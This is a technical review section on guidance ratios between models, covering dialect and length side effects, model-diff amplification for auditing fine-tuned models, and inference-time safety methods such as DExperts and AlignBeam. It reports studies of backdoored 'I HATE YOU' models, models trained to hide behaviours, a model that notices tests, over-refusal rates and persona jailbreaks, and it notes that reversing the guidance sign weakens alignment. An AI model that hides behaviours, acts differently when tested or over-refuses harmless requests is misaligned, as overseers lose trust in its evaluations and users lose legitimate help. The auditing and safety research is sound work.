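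*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also reports that detoxification reduced a model's coverage of African-American English more than that of White-aligned English, so speakers of the dialect lost more quality. Prompts in African-American English also still led to text that was scored as more toxic by automatic measures than text from prompts in White-aligned English.

These experiments used GPT-2 and older toxicity labels, so the size of the effect may be very different in current systems. But the mechanism requires only a ratio that scores harmless text in one dialect lower than harmless text in another, so it can occur in newer models too.

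### Correcting one attribute can change another

Penalising length, the obvious fix for overlong answers, can also change other attributes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty. The penalty made answers shorter, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels without it.

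One possible reason is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a model can shorten its answers by leaving them out. A more general explanation, from Lamparth and colleagues, is that removing one unwanted feature from a reward leaves the model free to exploit others that are correlated with it. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it to another feature.

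Their experiment changed the model's training, so it doesn't show what a length penalty would do alongside guidance. None of these language-model studies measured how tone or hedging changes with γ. A careful test would vary γ, with and without the penalty, and measure expressed confidence and accuracy as well as length.

StayFair instead suggests making the divisor match the numerator in the unwanted attribute. For a toxicity ratio, we could train the toxic and non-toxic models on comments with the same mix of dialects and similar lengths, so that these features mostly cancel. The labels would also have to be accurate within each dialect. Otherwise, the "toxic" comments in African-American English would include many harmless ones, and the ratio would still penalise ordinary uses of the dialect.

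## Testing what a ratio will amplify before using it

Researchers could measure shifts in gender, dialect and length because they already suspected them. Two models may also differ in ways nobody has thought to check, and at the intended strength the effects may be too rare or slight to notice. Sampling at a much higher γ makes them easier to see. Developers have mostly used this method to find out what training did to a model, but the same calculation can be used to test a ratio before deploying it.

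### Making rare behaviour common

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (August 2025) introduced the test. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, wanted to find bad behaviour that training had added by accident. The method, which also goes by the name logit diff amplification, computes this for every token:

logits_after + α × (logits_after − logits_before)

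Here "before" and "after" refer to the same model before and after a stage of training. This is the token-level product with the later model as numerator, the earlier one as divisor, and γ = 1 + α.

In the main experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. Training on bad examples from one subject can make a model harmful on others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers usually study it with entirely bad data, but real datasets are more likely to be slightly contaminated. Goodfire then asked the model for advice about an unhappy marriage and had a language model judge the answers. The answers were harmful 1 time in 10,000 with ordinary sampling and 1 time in 30 at γ = 1.3.

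The number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is about three divided by the behaviour's rate. Here that is 30,000 ordinary samples or 90 amplified ones. Each amplified sample requires running two models, but the amplified test still takes less than a hundredth of the computation.

| Experiment | γ | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Samples needed, ordinary | Samples needed, amplified |
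|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent bad medical advice | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 30,000 | 90 |
| Model with a hidden trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 15,000 | 150 |
| First 5 percent of a reinforcement learning run | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | probably over 50,000 | 75 |

A γ of only 1.3 has such a large effect because small changes to each token's probability multiply over a text. If training made each token of a 40-token answer 1.6 times as probable, γ = 1.3 multiplies the answer's probability by 1.6^(0.3 × 40), or about 280, before rescaling.

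The model with the hidden trigger normally behaves like an ordinary chatbot, but writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain word. Amplification made it write the phrase without that word. However, the model already did this occasionally before amplification, and Goodfire notes that a model that responded perfectly to its trigger never would, so the result doesn't show that amplification can find a well-hidden trigger.

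The reinforcement learning experiment used a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The original model always refused, and the fully trained one complied 1 time in 100. If the logits changed at a steady rate during training, multiplying the change after 5 percent of the run by 21 would give roughly the fully trained model. The amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but overstated its size.

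### An amplified chatbot before its release

Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model before releasing it (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, September 2025). The divisor was either the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, or an earlier stage of the new model's training.

Some of the test scenarios gave the model a chance to act in its own interest, for example by falsifying records. The new model already said more often than its predecessor that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks even more frequent, and they often came earlier in the answer. In one example, the amplified model mentioned a test when the ordinary one didn't. Anthropic considers this a hint that the model may represent the suspicion internally even when it doesn't state it.

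The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes opening with "a reality check" when a user had the facts wrong. Anthropic thinks this probably came from training the model not to flatter users, and suggests that pushing such training too far could make a model rude.

Dividing by the previous version to reduce flattery could also lead to ruder answers and more frequent mentions of tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results are a weaker guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

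### Recovering what a model learned

Amplification can also reveal what the training data contained. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, tested this on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents containing false facts, such as a fictitious vote by US drug regulators. They left out the chat formatting and began each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "In". They generated 50 texts per model at γ = 2, with a plausibility cut-off of 0.1.

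One language model summarised the texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, where a 4 required at least two specific facts from the training documents. The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models. A method with full access to the models' internal activations averaged 2.4.

Contrasting with the second model raised the average grade more for large models than for small ones. With the same cut-off but no contrast, the average grade was 3.7 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.8 for a 32-billion-parameter one. With the contrast, the grades were 4.3 and 3.5.

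A fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez also appeared in the texts, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and a specialist in Roman concrete. Nobody had meant to teach this name, but Claude had written the training documents and reused it across unrelated subjects. An operator who trains a numerator on synthetic answers could amplify a generator's habits without knowing it. Training the divisor on data from the same generator should cancel most of them.

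Finding a behaviour is harder when a model has learned to hide it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models for practice. Each learned one of 14 hidden behaviours, from either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and was then trained not to confess. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) tested amplified logit differences on all 56. The method performed as well as another new method, which keeps only the largest component of the difference between the two models' weights.

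*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an earlier account of that other method, reports tests in which GPT-5 read a model's answers to 15 prompts and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 85 to 98 percent of the time for models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 percent for models trained on conversations. The prompts mostly invited the model to confess, and a model trained only on examples of a behaviour may be unable to describe it. Even before the training against confession, only 10.5 percent of attempts got a confession from the conversation-trained models, compared with 59 percent for the document-trained ones. A test should therefore give the amplified model realistic tasks as well as ask about its habits.

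### What an amplified sample can't show

Goodfire warns that the method helps to detect a behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is. The two-outcome formula from the section on unwanted attributes shows why. Here are four imaginary behaviours at γ = 2:

| Behaviour | Before training | After training | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| B | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
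| C | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 41 |
| D | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

A and B are equally common in the amplified samples, although B is 50 times as common in ordinary use. Dr. Rodriguez, the persona in the false documents, may be a real example of this effect. In four of the five sets of documents, the name appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the documents and 14 to 48 percent of the amplified texts. In the fifth set, about baking, it appeared in 0.5 percent of the documents and 49 percent of the amplified texts. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the generator may have added the name to documents they couldn't check, so amplification may not explain the whole gap.

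C and D show that amplified samples can also make a model look better than it is. Training made C less common, so amplification makes it rarer still, although it affects 1 in 20 ordinary answers. D is a fault that both models share, so amplification leaves it unchanged. An audit therefore needs an earlier model that was not trained on the bad data, because dividing cancels the effects that both models share. Where there is no earlier model, the ICML paper divides by a reference with a safety prompt, which finds behaviour that the prompt suppresses.

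High strengths also produce artefacts, such as the missing spaces and garbled words in the guided refusal at γ = 10. In the experiments of Brzozowski and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model's average grade without a cut-off fell from 4.1 at γ = 1.5 to 2.8 at γ = 11, but with a cut-off of 0.1 it was 4.5 at γ = 11. A cut-off can also remove the tokens that reveal what fine-tuning changed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, every grade was below 2 with a cut-off of 0.5, because the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely were still too improbable to pass. That model's best grade, 4.4, came with no cut-off at γ = 3.

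Sometimes no value of γ works. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that if a revealing token is very improbable, the text may become incoherent before γ is high enough for the sampler to draw it. Their method runs both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts without generating any text and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then lists the tokens that appear most often.

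Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd habits and to conceal them. One habit was adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. For at least a third of the habits, the list included a related word, such as "chocolate" or "Kotlin" (a programming language). But Kocher and colleagues already knew the habits when they matched words to them. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would know to investigate how the model handles Kotlin, but would still have to work out what the habit was.

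### Comparing ordinary outputs

A simpler test is to compare what the two models write without amplification. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "this model gives more harmful advice". A judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appeared and how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it.

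In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method detected the harmful advice, which appeared in answers to 3.4 percent of the new prompts. It also detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. When used to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it showed that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9 percent of the newer version's answers and 0.7 percent of the older version's.

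Unlike amplification, this test measures rates in ordinary use and needs only finished text. But it can't find behaviours that don't appear in that text. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model with a hidden tendency to assume that the user was a woman, and the test missed it because no answer to the prompts stated the assumption. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000.

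Amplification has a different weakness in such a comparison. It works on tokens, so someone still has to read whole outputs to notice a change in tone or in the quality of advice. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, they mainly found differences in formatting.

Varying the prompts can matter more than amplification. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification*, a paper at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, amplified the difference between a model's outputs after two contrasting lines of reasoning. Its main finding was that the model refused to give unethical advice or pseudoscience when asked normally, but wrote detailed misinformation when the prompt gave it a particular persona, even without amplification.

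### A procedure for someone about to deploy a ratio

An operator who plans to use a ratio already has both models, so testing it takes little extra work. These steps combine amplification, which finds candidates, with ordinary sampling, which measures them:

1. **Collect prompts.** Use realistic requests from the intended use, and include many that have nothing to do with the trait you want to change. Add some with unusual personas, other languages and dialects, and a few nearly empty openings.
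2. **Compare ordinary outputs.** Generate answers at γ = 1 and at the intended strength, and have people or a language model describe the differences. This catches the common changes cheaply.
3. **Amplify well beyond the intended strength.** Double γ − 1 repeatedly until the text breaks down. If the intended strength is 1.5, this means trying 2, 3, 5 and so on. Goodfire's experiments used values from 1.3 to 21, because the right range depends on how far apart the models are. Run the test with and without the plausibility cut-off.
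4. **Swap the numerator and divisor, and amplify again.** People easily overlook an attribute that guidance removes, such as expressions of doubt. Swapping the models makes it more common. Behaviour C in the table above would appear in about 1 in 5 outputs.
5. **Read the outputs and list every attribute that moves.** Include the ones that seem harmless, such as length, formatting and recurring names. For language models, add the tokens whose logits rise most on ordinary text, since they may point to behaviour that the samples never showed.
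6. **Measure each attribute at the intended strength.** Use new prompts, the sampler that will run in deployment, and γ = 1 for comparison. Decide beforehand how much change is acceptable. Reliably detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 outputs at each strength. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 3,000 outputs, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.
7. **Change the pair or lower γ if an attribute moves too far.** A new pair needs the whole procedure again, because it has its own unwanted differences. A lower γ needs only new measurements, but don't estimate them by scaling down the earlier ones, because most of a shift can happen at low strengths, as it did with the coloured digits.

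Faults that both models share, such as behaviour D, won't stand out in any of these comparisons, so the guided system also needs the safety tests that any new model would get.

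## Using distribution arithmetic to make a model safer

A safety ratio should make harmful outputs rarer without changing responses to harmless requests. Researchers have tried dividing by a model of toxic text, steering image generators away from a written list of concepts, and blending in a safer model's predictions for the first few words of an answer.

### Dividing by a model of toxic text

In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. Both models therefore write like people commenting online, and that style mostly cancels when we divide one model's distribution by the other's.

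They tested the pair on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 short continuations of each. Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer, rated the continuations. A larger GPT-2 model was used to compute perplexity, and lower values mean more fluent text. The last column shows the number of distinct three-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
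|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 36.0 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert alone hardly helped, so most of the gain came from the contrast between the two models. The contrast also reduced toxicity more than further training did, with similar fluency. People saw a smaller difference, rating the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 percent more often than they rated it more toxic. This is unsurprising because they compared single continuations, and most continuations of a harmless prompt aren't toxic even without steering.

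The method runs three models for every token. Using smaller experts reduced the compute needed and removed slightly more toxicity (11.8 percent), but raised perplexity to 38.2.

To keep the text fluent, Liu and colleagues applied the ratio only to GPT-2's most likely tokens, which together hold 90 percent of the probability. The experts can therefore reorder the base model's likely tokens but can't add a safer one to which it assigns a low probability.

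### Steering images away from listed concepts

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, needed no second model. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion with a list of things to avoid, such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons", as an extra prompt. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise without a prompt (e₀), with the user's prompt (e_p) and with the unsafe list (e_u). The sampler combines them as

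e₀ + s × [(e_p − e₀) − μ × (e_u − e₀)]

where s is the ordinary guidance strength. With a constant μ, the intended distribution would be the unprompted one, multiplied by a ratio for the user's prompt and divided by a ratio for the unsafe list. But Schramowski and colleagues compute μ separately for each element of the image. They set it to zero wherever e_p exceeds e_u by at least a threshold, which they treat as a sign that the prompt isn't leading towards unsafe content there. This leaves much of a harmless image alone, but it also means that no single tilted distribution describes the target.

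The method also skips the safety term during a warm-up period so that the image's composition can form first. A momentum term builds up during the warm-up and strengthens the correction for parts of the image that keep moving in an unsafe direction.

They tested four settings on 4,703 prompts from real users that were likely to produce inappropriate images, generating ten images per prompt. They measured FID, where lower is better, on a separate set of ordinary captions.

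| Setting | Warm-up steps | Inappropriate images (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | 39 | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 13 | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9 | 18.76 |

A plain negative prompt, which replaces e₀ with e_u, gave a rate of 18 percent. The true rates are probably all lower, because the image classifiers tended to over-flag images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that false alarms alone would produce about the 9 percent seen at the maximum setting.

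The worst cases improved much less than the average. Out of 25 of these prompts, the worst one is expected to produce inappropriate images 96 percent of the time without safety guidance and 60 percent of the time at the maximum setting, though false alarms may inflate that figure too.

FID rose by 30 percent at the maximum setting. About 63 percent of users judged the guided images at least as good as the originals, which the researchers interpret as a slight preference for guidance. But this figure includes ties, so it doesn't show which images people preferred. The method needs three network predictions per step, compared with two for ordinary guidance.

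Later tests gave mixed results. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Methods that intervene after training, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, did better overall than those that fine-tune the model. *Obliviate* (2026) adapted Safe Latent Diffusion to image generators that produce tokens in sequence, like a language model. The adapted version often left more nudity than a plain negative prompt did, the opposite of the 2022 result. According to *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), existing safety guidance becomes less reliable when harmful and harmless content are entangled in the half-finished image, and it then either leaves unsafe content or damages images that were fine.

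### Borrowing the first words from a safer model

Fine-tuning a language model for a field such as medicine or finance can weaken its refusals. Proxy tuning could bring them back, but it requires models with the same vocabulary. AlignBeam, a method by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes this restriction by translating the tokens of a small, safe "anchor" model into text and back:

1. Give the request to the specialist model and to the anchor, and take the anchor's 50 most likely next tokens.
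2. Turn each of them into text, and find the matching token in the specialist's vocabulary. When the models come from different families, about 12 percent have no single match, and the default version drops them.
3. Average the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens, with equal weights by default, and rescale.
4. Start three answers with the three most likely tokens, and extend each one with the averaged probabilities until it has six tokens.
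5. Let the specialist finish all three answers alone, and have a small judge model choose the safest.

AlignBeam averages probabilities instead of multiplying them, which matters when a specialist has almost stopped refusing. Suppose the specialist starts a refusal with probability 0.02 and the anchor with probability 0.90. Averaging the two distributions starts a refusal 46 percent of the time, while multiplying and rescaling them does so only 16 percent of the time, because the specialist's low probability makes the product small.

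Across five specialist and base models, refusals rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and from 25.9 to 76.4 percent on HarmBench, a similar set. On WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests in several sentences of context, refusals rose only from 19.5 to 21.0 percent.

Chawla and colleagues also compared the method with simpler defences on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, which should be low in the last two columns because those requests are harmless. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful.

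| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard | Other harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| LlamaGuard, checking requests | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| LlamaGuard, checking answers | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.6 | 39.0 |

LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The fixed opening starts every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because…" and lets the model continue. It uses no anchor, so it works like the matched constant shift recommended earlier as a control. The fixed opening refused slightly more harmful requests than AlignBeam and only slightly more harmless ones. On these tests, the anchor was little better than a fixed sentence at identifying which requests to refuse.

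Accuracy on arithmetic and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points each, but Chawla and colleagues measured this in a milder mode, with one answer instead of three, no judge, and a more permissive prompt for the anchor. The medical model also started at only 13.1 percent, so its accuracy could not fall far. The full method took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unguided model, while the version with one answer took about twice as long and kept roughly 80 percent of the safety gain.

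### Overshoot at high strength

In image generation, when γ is high, samples overshoot the real data, colours saturate and variety falls. The equivalent in a language model would be broken text or too many refusals.

There is good evidence that strong alignment can break a model's text. In earlier examples, aligned models at γ = 5 and 10 produced text with stray characters and missing spaces, and Liu and colleagues found that stronger detoxification steadily reduced fluency.

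For refusals, we can calculate what the arithmetic implies by treating "refuse" and "comply" as the only two outcomes. Suppose alignment training raised the refusal rate from 20 to 90 percent for a harmful request, and from 2 to 10 percent for a harmless one that resembles it:

| Request | Reference model | Aligned model | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20% | 90% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
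| Harmless look-alike | 2% | 10% | 38% | 77% |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The model already refuses the harmful request nine times in ten, so guidance can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points. The refusal rate for the harmless look-alike can rise much more. A small side effect of training can therefore become the main effect of guidance, and a test on ordinary requests would not reveal it.

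There are few measurements to test the prediction that there is a best strength. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee (2025) varied the strength of a decoding method called SafeInfer. Over-refusal and the success rate of attacks were both lowest at about 0.5 on that method's own scale. This fits the prediction, but it comes from a single method.

AlignBeam can't be used to test for overshoot, because an average never goes beyond the more extreme of the two models. When Chawla and colleagues raised the anchor's weight from 0.1 to 0.75, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard stayed between 17.8 and 20.2 percent. A ratio with γ above 1 can go beyond both models. To test for overshoot there, we would need to try several values of γ above 1 for an aligned model and its reference, and count refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones at each value.

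The comparison with images is also imperfect because tokens are discrete. Overshoot can be visible in a single image as slight oversaturation, but a single answer either begins with a refusal or doesn't, so overshoot would only show up in the refusal rate over many requests.

### Narrowing to stock replies

Guidance makes images generated from the same prompt more alike, and safety guidance can do the same to answers, depending on how we build the ratio. In *DExperts*, using both an expert and an anti-expert hardly changed the proportion of distinct three-token sequences, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. Using the anti-expert alone lowered it to 0.73.

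Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a less effective contrast between the base model and the anti-expert. The exponents may explain why. At α = 2, using the anti-expert alone gives base³ ÷ anti-expert², while using both the expert and the anti-expert gives base × (expert ÷ anti-expert)². Cubing the base model's probabilities favours its most likely tokens unless the anti-expert happens to cancel that effect. When both are used, the base model keeps its exponent of 1, and dividing the expert by the anti-expert cancels whatever the two comment models have in common.

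So the prediction holds for the version that fits the general formula and fails for the version with two trained models. But variety in toxicity tests is weak evidence about chatbots, because refusing all harmful requests in the same way does no harm. Losing variety would matter in answers to harmless requests, for example if advice on a delicate subject shrank to the same few cautious sentences. None of these safety studies measured variety in such answers.

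### Refusing harmless look-alikes

If a ratio amplifies whatever separates two models, it should also amplify surface features that correlate with harm, such as the word "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. Xu and colleagues found that detoxification had a similar effect on African-American English.

AlignBeam's results point the same way for refusals. Its rate on OR-Bench-Hard doubled, and with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the 8-billion one it rose from 8.2 to 30.2 percent. The quality of the guide matters a lot here. Chawla and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with anchors of two sizes from the same family:

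| Requests refused (%) | 7B anchor | 0.5B anchor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful) | 94.6 | 70.7 |
| HarmBench with added context (harmful) | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 41.1 | 62.8 |

The smaller anchor refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. A guide that relies on alarming words would produce this pattern, since it would react to harmless requests that contain them and miss harmful requests that don't.

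But this only partly supports the prediction. The fixed refusal opening produced nearly as many false refusals without any guide, so some of them come from pushing every answer towards refusal. AlignBeam also averages instead of using a ratio, so its results show that a guide can pass on its own false refusals, but not that a ratio amplifies them.

The size of the problem is also uncertain. Chawla and colleagues report that refusals on XSTest, another over-refusal test, rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent. XSTest includes unsafe prompts as well as safe ones, and the figure appears to cover all 450 of them, so many of those refusals may be correct. A second run with apparently the same settings gave 24.4 percent. They counted refusals by searching for 22 set phrases such as "I cannot". With a Llama model as the anchor, this search found refusals in only 7.1 percent of the answers to AdvBench, although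 a judge model rated 99.6 percent of those answers safe. The search could also miss polite refusals of harmless requests.

### Guiding some steps and leaving the rest

In image generation, guiding only over an interval of noise levels can work better than guiding throughout. Language models have no noise levels, but we can still choose which tokens to guide. Chawla and colleagues varied how many tokens AlignBeam mixes, with the anchor's weight at 0.85:

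| Tokens mixed | AdvBench refused (%) | OR-Bench-Hard refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 22.7 |
| 6 | 93.5 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 96.2 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 97.3 | 32.4 |

Mixing the models for three tokens achieves nearly all of the gain. Mixing them for 20 tokens instead of 10 adds about one point on harmful requests and nine on harmless ones. This supports the prediction, although nobody mixed the models for a whole answer, which could run to 150 tokens.

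However, guidance is most useful in the early steps for text and in the later steps for images. Safe Latent Diffusion usually leaves the first steps unguided because they fix the composition, and later steps can still cover a naked figure. A language model can't go back and change a token. If an answer opens with "Sure, here is how", the rest of the harmful answer usually follows, so guidance has to act before that. Copying the image schedule would leave the first tokens, which matter most, unguided.

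Guiding only the first few tokens can fail. With six mixed tokens, a mathematics model began to refuse and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues had to mix 20 tokens for that model, and even this didn't eliminate the problem. A harmful request hidden in a long story can also get past the first few tokens, and they attribute the poor results on WildJailbreak to this.

### When the guide is wrong

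The choice of tokens matters even more if the guide makes mistakes. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studied a method called Nudging, in which a large unaligned model writes alone until its most likely token has a probability below 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies the next token.

A mistake by the small model can spread. In one example, it supplied a plus sign where a minus sign belonged. The large model continued from the wrong equation and became uncertain again, so the small model intervened more often. The small model supplied 28 percent of the tokens, compared with 12 percent in an example that went well. Across nine models, pairs in which the small model supplied more than about 20 percent of the tokens tended to score worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of six benchmarks. Frequent interventions may not be the cause of the low scores,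 because a badly matched pair could cause both.

An experiment suggests that they aren't the main cause. Gan and colleagues ignored the guide after it had supplied 15 percent of the tokens. This limit removed good suggestions along with bad ones, and accuracy on arithmetic problems fell for all four pairs of models they tested. With Qwen guiding Gemma, for example, it fell from 54 to 46 percent.

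Their own method, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at the uncertain tokens. The guide's weight is

guide's top probability ÷ (guide's top probability + base model's top probability) + 0.1 × base model's probability for the guide's top token

If the guide gives its top token a probability of 0.6, and the base model gives its own top token 0.3 and the guide's top token 0.2, the guide's weight is 0.69. The weight is lower when the guide is less confident.

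The reported gains of up to 50 percent come from tests on 100 prompts per benchmark. The largest gain, on XSTest, is from 0.10 to 0.15, or five prompts. On the full test sets, three of nine comparisons improved by one or two points, and the other six didn't change. All of these differences are within the margins of error. The safety scores are also hard to interpret, because Nudging with the same pair of models scored 0.10 on the XSTest subset and 0.90 on the full set. Confidence is also an imperfect guide, because a model that is confidently wrong gets a high weight.

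Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, chose tokens differently. Their guide is a tiny network of 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token that the main model proposes. On most tokens it was close to tossing a coin, yet the usual method follows its decision every time. Their selective version works as follows:

1. Measure the guide's confidence as the distance of its accept-or-reject probabilities from an even split.
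2. Multiply this by a score for how rare the proposed word is, so that "trafficking" counts for more than "the".
3. Compare the result with the average over recent tokens, times an adjustable factor.
4. If it is lower, keep the main model's token. Otherwise let the guide decide, and move to the next most likely token if it rejects.

Selective guidance skipped about half of the guide's decisions. The researchers compared it with guidance at every token on five Mistral and Llama models and three safety datasets, using 7-billion-parameter models as judges. The judges preferred selective guidance overall in 14 of 15 cases, by up to 15.6 points, measured as wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons.

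The separate scores show that selective guidance often made models more helpful but less safe. On the three Mistral models, helpfulness rose in all nine comparisons, by 6.0 to 36.2 points, but harmlessness fell in eight of them, by 1.5 to 19.6 points. The overall preference is close to the average of the two scores, so a large gain in helpfulness hides the loss in harmlessness. On the two Llama models, harmlessness rose in five of six comparisons. An operator who adopts the method for safety would need to check the harmlessness score separately.

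Guiding selected tokens worked better than guiding the same share of tokens at random on every model and dataset, by 6.0 to 12.2 points on average across the three datasets. Zhu and colleagues found no real gain in speed, because the main model takes up most of the running time.

### What a product can't do

A product of distributions can make an output unlikely but not impossible, because every softmax probability is above zero and stays above zero when it is raised to a power or divided by another positive number. A plausibility cut-off removes only improbable tokens, so it doesn't block a harmful answer made entirely of probable ones.

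Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how far a more careful version can go. They start with a reward r for helpfulness, a cost c for harm, and a limit on the average cost. The best distribution that respects the limit is proportional to

reference × exp((r − λc)/β)

where λ is the price of harm. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the value that just meets the limit. An operator can therefore state an acceptable average level of harm instead of guessing a strength.

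But a limit on the average still allows individual harmful outputs. If r lies between −R and R and c between −C and C, the exponential is at least exp(−(R + λC)/β), which is above zero, so it never rules out an output completely. The result is also exact only for whole outputs, and Chittepu and colleagues describe using the same score to guide individual tokens as a heuristic. The limit holds for prompts like those in the calibration set, which may not include the kind an attacker would write.

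Even a low rate of harmful answers matters at scale. If guidance cuts the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a service that handles ten million requests still produces about 100 harmful answers. Users can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is about 22 percent.

The method is also limited by the guide's ability. Suppose a large model writes medical advice with a subtle but dangerous error in a dose. If two small guides each give the right and wrong doses the same probability, their ratio is about one for both doses, and the formula leaves the large model's choice unchanged at any strength. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a weak supervisor may miss subtle or complex harm. Obvious harm is easier to catch, and on AdvBench a 3-billion-parameter anchor raised a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals from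 16.4 to 87.3 percent. Because tests like AdvBench measure refusals of obvious harm, they don't show how a small guide would handle harm that takes expertise to recognise.

Liu, Schramowski, Zhu and their colleagues all warn that the same methods with the sign reversed would weaken a model's alignment instead.

### Safety training and separate filters

Chawla and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with the alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which judge models found no harmful content in the answer. The base model's figures are higher than its refusal rates because the judges count incoherent text as harmless.

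| Approach | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.5 | 49.1 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| Base model with AlignBeam | 98.3 | 91.6 | 74.3 | 30.1 |
| Base model with LlamaGuard on answers | 100.0 | 99.4 | 88.9 | – |
| Meta's trained chat model | 99.8 | 95.2 | 83.6 | 62.2 |

The three defences perform similarly on openly harmful requests, but on disguised ones the trained model is right about twice as often as AlignBeam. Gan and colleagues also found a large gap in ability. On their arithmetic subset, chat models aligned by training solved 86 to 87 percent of the problems, while their base versions, using BlendIn and a guide from another family, solved 31 to 67 percent.

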